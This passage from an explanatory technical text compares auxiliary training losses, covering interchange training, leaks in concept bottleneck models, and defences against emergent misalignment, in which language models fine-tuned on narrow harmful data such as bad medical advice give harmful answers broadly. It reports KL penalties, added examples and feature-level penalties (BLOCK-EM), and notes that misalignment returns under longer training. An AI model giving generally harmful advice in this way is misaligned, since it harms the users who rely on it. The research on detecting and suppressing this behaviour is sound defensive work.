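| Ordinary, with recombined images | 99.4% | 90.9% | 92.0% |

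Multi-task training and interchange training used the same intermediate values in the same place, but only interchange training helped. Multi-task training makes each digit readable by a linear classifier, but the later layers can still ignore the digit or handle it differently at each position. The interchange loss trains the later layers to use the digit as the algorithm would.

The last two rows weaken this conclusion. Interchange training failed when it swapped digits only between matching positions, but succeeded when it could also move digits to different positions. Those moves expose the later layers to combinations missing from the training set. Cutting up the training images and recombining them as ordinary examples supplies similar information, and it reached 90.9%. Most of the gain may therefore come from the extra information rather than the form of the loss.

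A language task in the same paper separates the two better. The researchers fine-tuned BERT to judge how two sentences are related, and recombining phrases from the training sentences was enough for perfect accuracy. Interchange training also came close to 100%, so the two kinds of network had nearly the same outputs, but only the networks trained with interchange gave the algorithm's answer after swaps.

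This is good evidence of a difference in mechanism, although the test is the one that interchange training optimises.

Multi-task training can help. In a third task, a network had to follow written commands in a grid world. On commands with new combinations of colour and shape, it scored 76.9% with multi-task training, 74.1% with interchange training and 56.0% with neither. On new combinations involving size, multi-task training did not help, but interchange training raised the score from 41.7% to 65.7%.

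### Leaks in concept bottlenecks

Concept bottleneck models take a more drastic approach and allow information to reach the answer only through named concepts. A bird classifier might first predict whether the bird has webbed feet, a hooked beak and so on, then classify the bird from these predictions alone. The loss is

L = L_label + λ·Σ L_concept

where the sum covers all the concepts. Unlike an ordinary auxiliary head, the concept predictions remain part of the network after training, so the answer has to depend on them.

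The final classifier may depend on more than what the concepts mean, because the concept layer usually passes on probabilities, which can carry more information than a yes or no. Suppose the network gives "webbed feet" a probability of 0.98 when a web-footed bird is on water and 0.90 when it is on land. Both predictions are correct, but the final classifier can still recover the background, a spurious cue, by checking whether the probability is above 0.94.

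Training on the label loss can encourage such a leak. The concept loss is −ln 0.98 = 0.02 for birds on water and −ln 0.90 = 0.105 for birds on land. If half of the web-footed birds are on land, predicting 0.90 instead of 0.98 for that half raises the average concept loss for web-footed birds by about 0.043. If the background also determined a label that would otherwise be a 50/50 guess, the leak could reduce the label loss by up to ln 2, or 0.69. That maximum reduction would outweigh the added concept loss for any λ below about 16. With a larger λ, the network could use a smaller gap, such as 0.98 and 0.97, and the final classifier could amplify it.

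Training the concept predictor first and then freezing it removes this incentive but may not stop the leak. The predictor may be less certain about feet on land because it saw fewer of them there, and the final classifier can learn to exploit that difference in certainty. Rounding each concept to 0 or 1 limits it to one bit, much as discrete states limited what the algorithmic networks could carry between steps. However, the pattern of errors across several rounded concepts can still encode a spurious cue.

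High concept accuracy doesn't show that a model uses the concepts as intended. A better test is to change the webbed-feet score from 0.90 to 0.98, or set both scores to 1, and see whether the answer changes. If it does, the model was using something besides the presence of webbed feet.

### Narrow and general misalignment

Emergent misalignment in language models is another case in which two rules fit the same training data. A model fine-tuned on a narrow set of harmful answers, such as bad medical advice, also starts to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. The data fit both a narrow rule, "give bad medical advice", and a general one, "give bad advice", and ordinary fine-tuning tends to produce the general rule.

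Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, recount an explanation by Soligo and colleagues. According to this work, general misalignment is easier to learn because it requires a smaller change to the weights and is a more stable solution. Adding a KL penalty suppresses it:

L = L_main + λ·D_KL(new model, original model)

The KL divergence D_KL measures how far the new model's probabilities for the next token differ from those of the original.

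Kaczér and colleagues tested this penalty on a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. They compared it with a method that changes only the data, by adding 5% more examples of good behaviour. They chose examples to which misaligned models assigned a much lower probability than an aligned model did. Each cell gives the share of misaligned answers to general questions, then to questions from the training domain.

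| Training data | No defence | KL penalty | Added examples |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Insecure code | 4.0% / 51.6% | 0.4% / 25.7% | 0.3% / 52.8% |
| Legal advice | 25.3% / 22.7% | 2.2% / 8.7% | 0.8% / 21.7% |
| Medical advice | 19.8% / 51.7% | 1.6% / 35.8% | 1.5% / 52.4% |
| Security advice | 26.3% / 16.8% | 2.0% / 6.6% | 1.3% / 18.2% |

The KL penalty cut general misalignment by more than 90% in every domain, and narrow misalignment by 31% to 62%. It therefore favoured the narrow rule but made the model learn less overall. In another test, the model had to learn new meanings for arithmetic symbols. It scored 30% or more with ordinary fine-tuning and at most 1% with the penalty. The added examples separated the two rules more cleanly, although each figure comes from a single run.

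Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues reached a different ranking in *Selective Generalization*. In their comparison of seven methods, mixing in examples of aligned behaviour was not enough, and a KL penalty did better than more sophisticated methods. They also found a trade-off between alignment and capabilities. The two studies applied their penalties to different data, which may explain part of the disagreement. Kaczér and colleagues applied theirs to the harmful training examples, where it directly opposed the main loss, while Azarbal and colleagues applied theirs to separate alignment data, where it specifies which behaviour should stay the same.

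### What happens when the extra loss is gone

Kaczér and colleagues, citing work by Soligo and colleagues, report that the model loses the narrow rule and becomes generally misaligned again after a little further training without the KL penalty. The penalty had kept the model at a solution that ordinary training moves away from.

A mechanism selected by an extra loss can disappear once that loss is removed, even if it fits the training data perfectly, when something in the remaining training favours another. Suppose a researcher drops the penalty on w2 in the two-weight model once the weights have reached (1, 0). The main loss is zero there, so the weights stay where they are. If the researcher then adds a weak weight decay, 0.01·(w1² + w2²), it favours (1/2, 1/2), where the sum of squares is smaller. With a learning rate of 0.125, the difference between the weights halves about every 277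 steps, and the model gradually returns to averaging its inputs.

For emergent misalignment, the main loss may favour the general rule over the narrow one. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* tested 29 learning-rate schedules on one model and one domain. None improved general alignment while keeping training loss similar or lower. This fits the idea that the narrow rule has a higher training loss, but the experiment varied only the schedule.

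Some mechanisms do persist. Shapiro (2026), in *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model*, modified a small Qwen2.5 model to run its 12 middle layers repeatedly. The model had to follow a chain such as "Ben passes to Max, Max passes to Eve" for a given number of steps. An extra loss first trained it to hold the next name after each loop. For the last 1,000 training steps, the loss scored only the final answers.

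After those steps, 625 of 640 intermediate states on new problems were still correct. When Shapiro made the model run for more loops than a problem required, 357 of 384 extra states held the next name in the chain, and only one repeated the answer. The model had evidently kept a rule for taking one step, rather than just learning to produce the answer and stop.

The stepwise rule probably persisted because it already gave correct final answers, so the remaining loss did little to change it. The implicit chain-of-thought network for multiplication also kept its solution under ordinary training. But a mechanism that persists through further training on one task can still be lost when the model is trained on another. When Shapiro then trained the model to follow the chain backwards, no version learned this while keeping both the forward rule and its general abilities.

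Even an extra loss that stays in place may not keep a behaviour away. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, looked for features inside an eight-billion-parameter Llama model that control emergent misalignment. They kept 20 features that passed a causal test in both directions: strengthening the feature made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made a misaligned model behave better. For most features the penalty during fine-tuning was

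max(0, z − z_original)²

where z is the feature's activation. It applies only if fine-tuning makes the feature stronger than in the original model. For features that misalignment weakens, the penalty works in the opposite direction.

Averaged over six kinds of harmful training data, this method reduced general misalignment by 93% and performance on the narrow task by about 4%. Penalising random features did not have the same effect, so the method passes the kind of placebo test that HINT and SCR failed. It also gave a better trade-off than a KL penalty.

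These results come from a single pass through the data. With more passes, misalignment gradually returned even under a strong penalty. Freezing all the layers after the penalised one did not prevent this. But the misalignment disappeared when Ustaomeroglu and Qu replaced the penalised layer's activations with those of the original model at each generated token. The harmful signal was therefore already present at that layer, most likely in features that the penalty did not cover.

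A new search found more features that could control misalignment, and penalising these along with the original set kept misalignment lower during long training. The extra loss had changed how the model produced harmful answers, but longer training brought much of the behaviour back.
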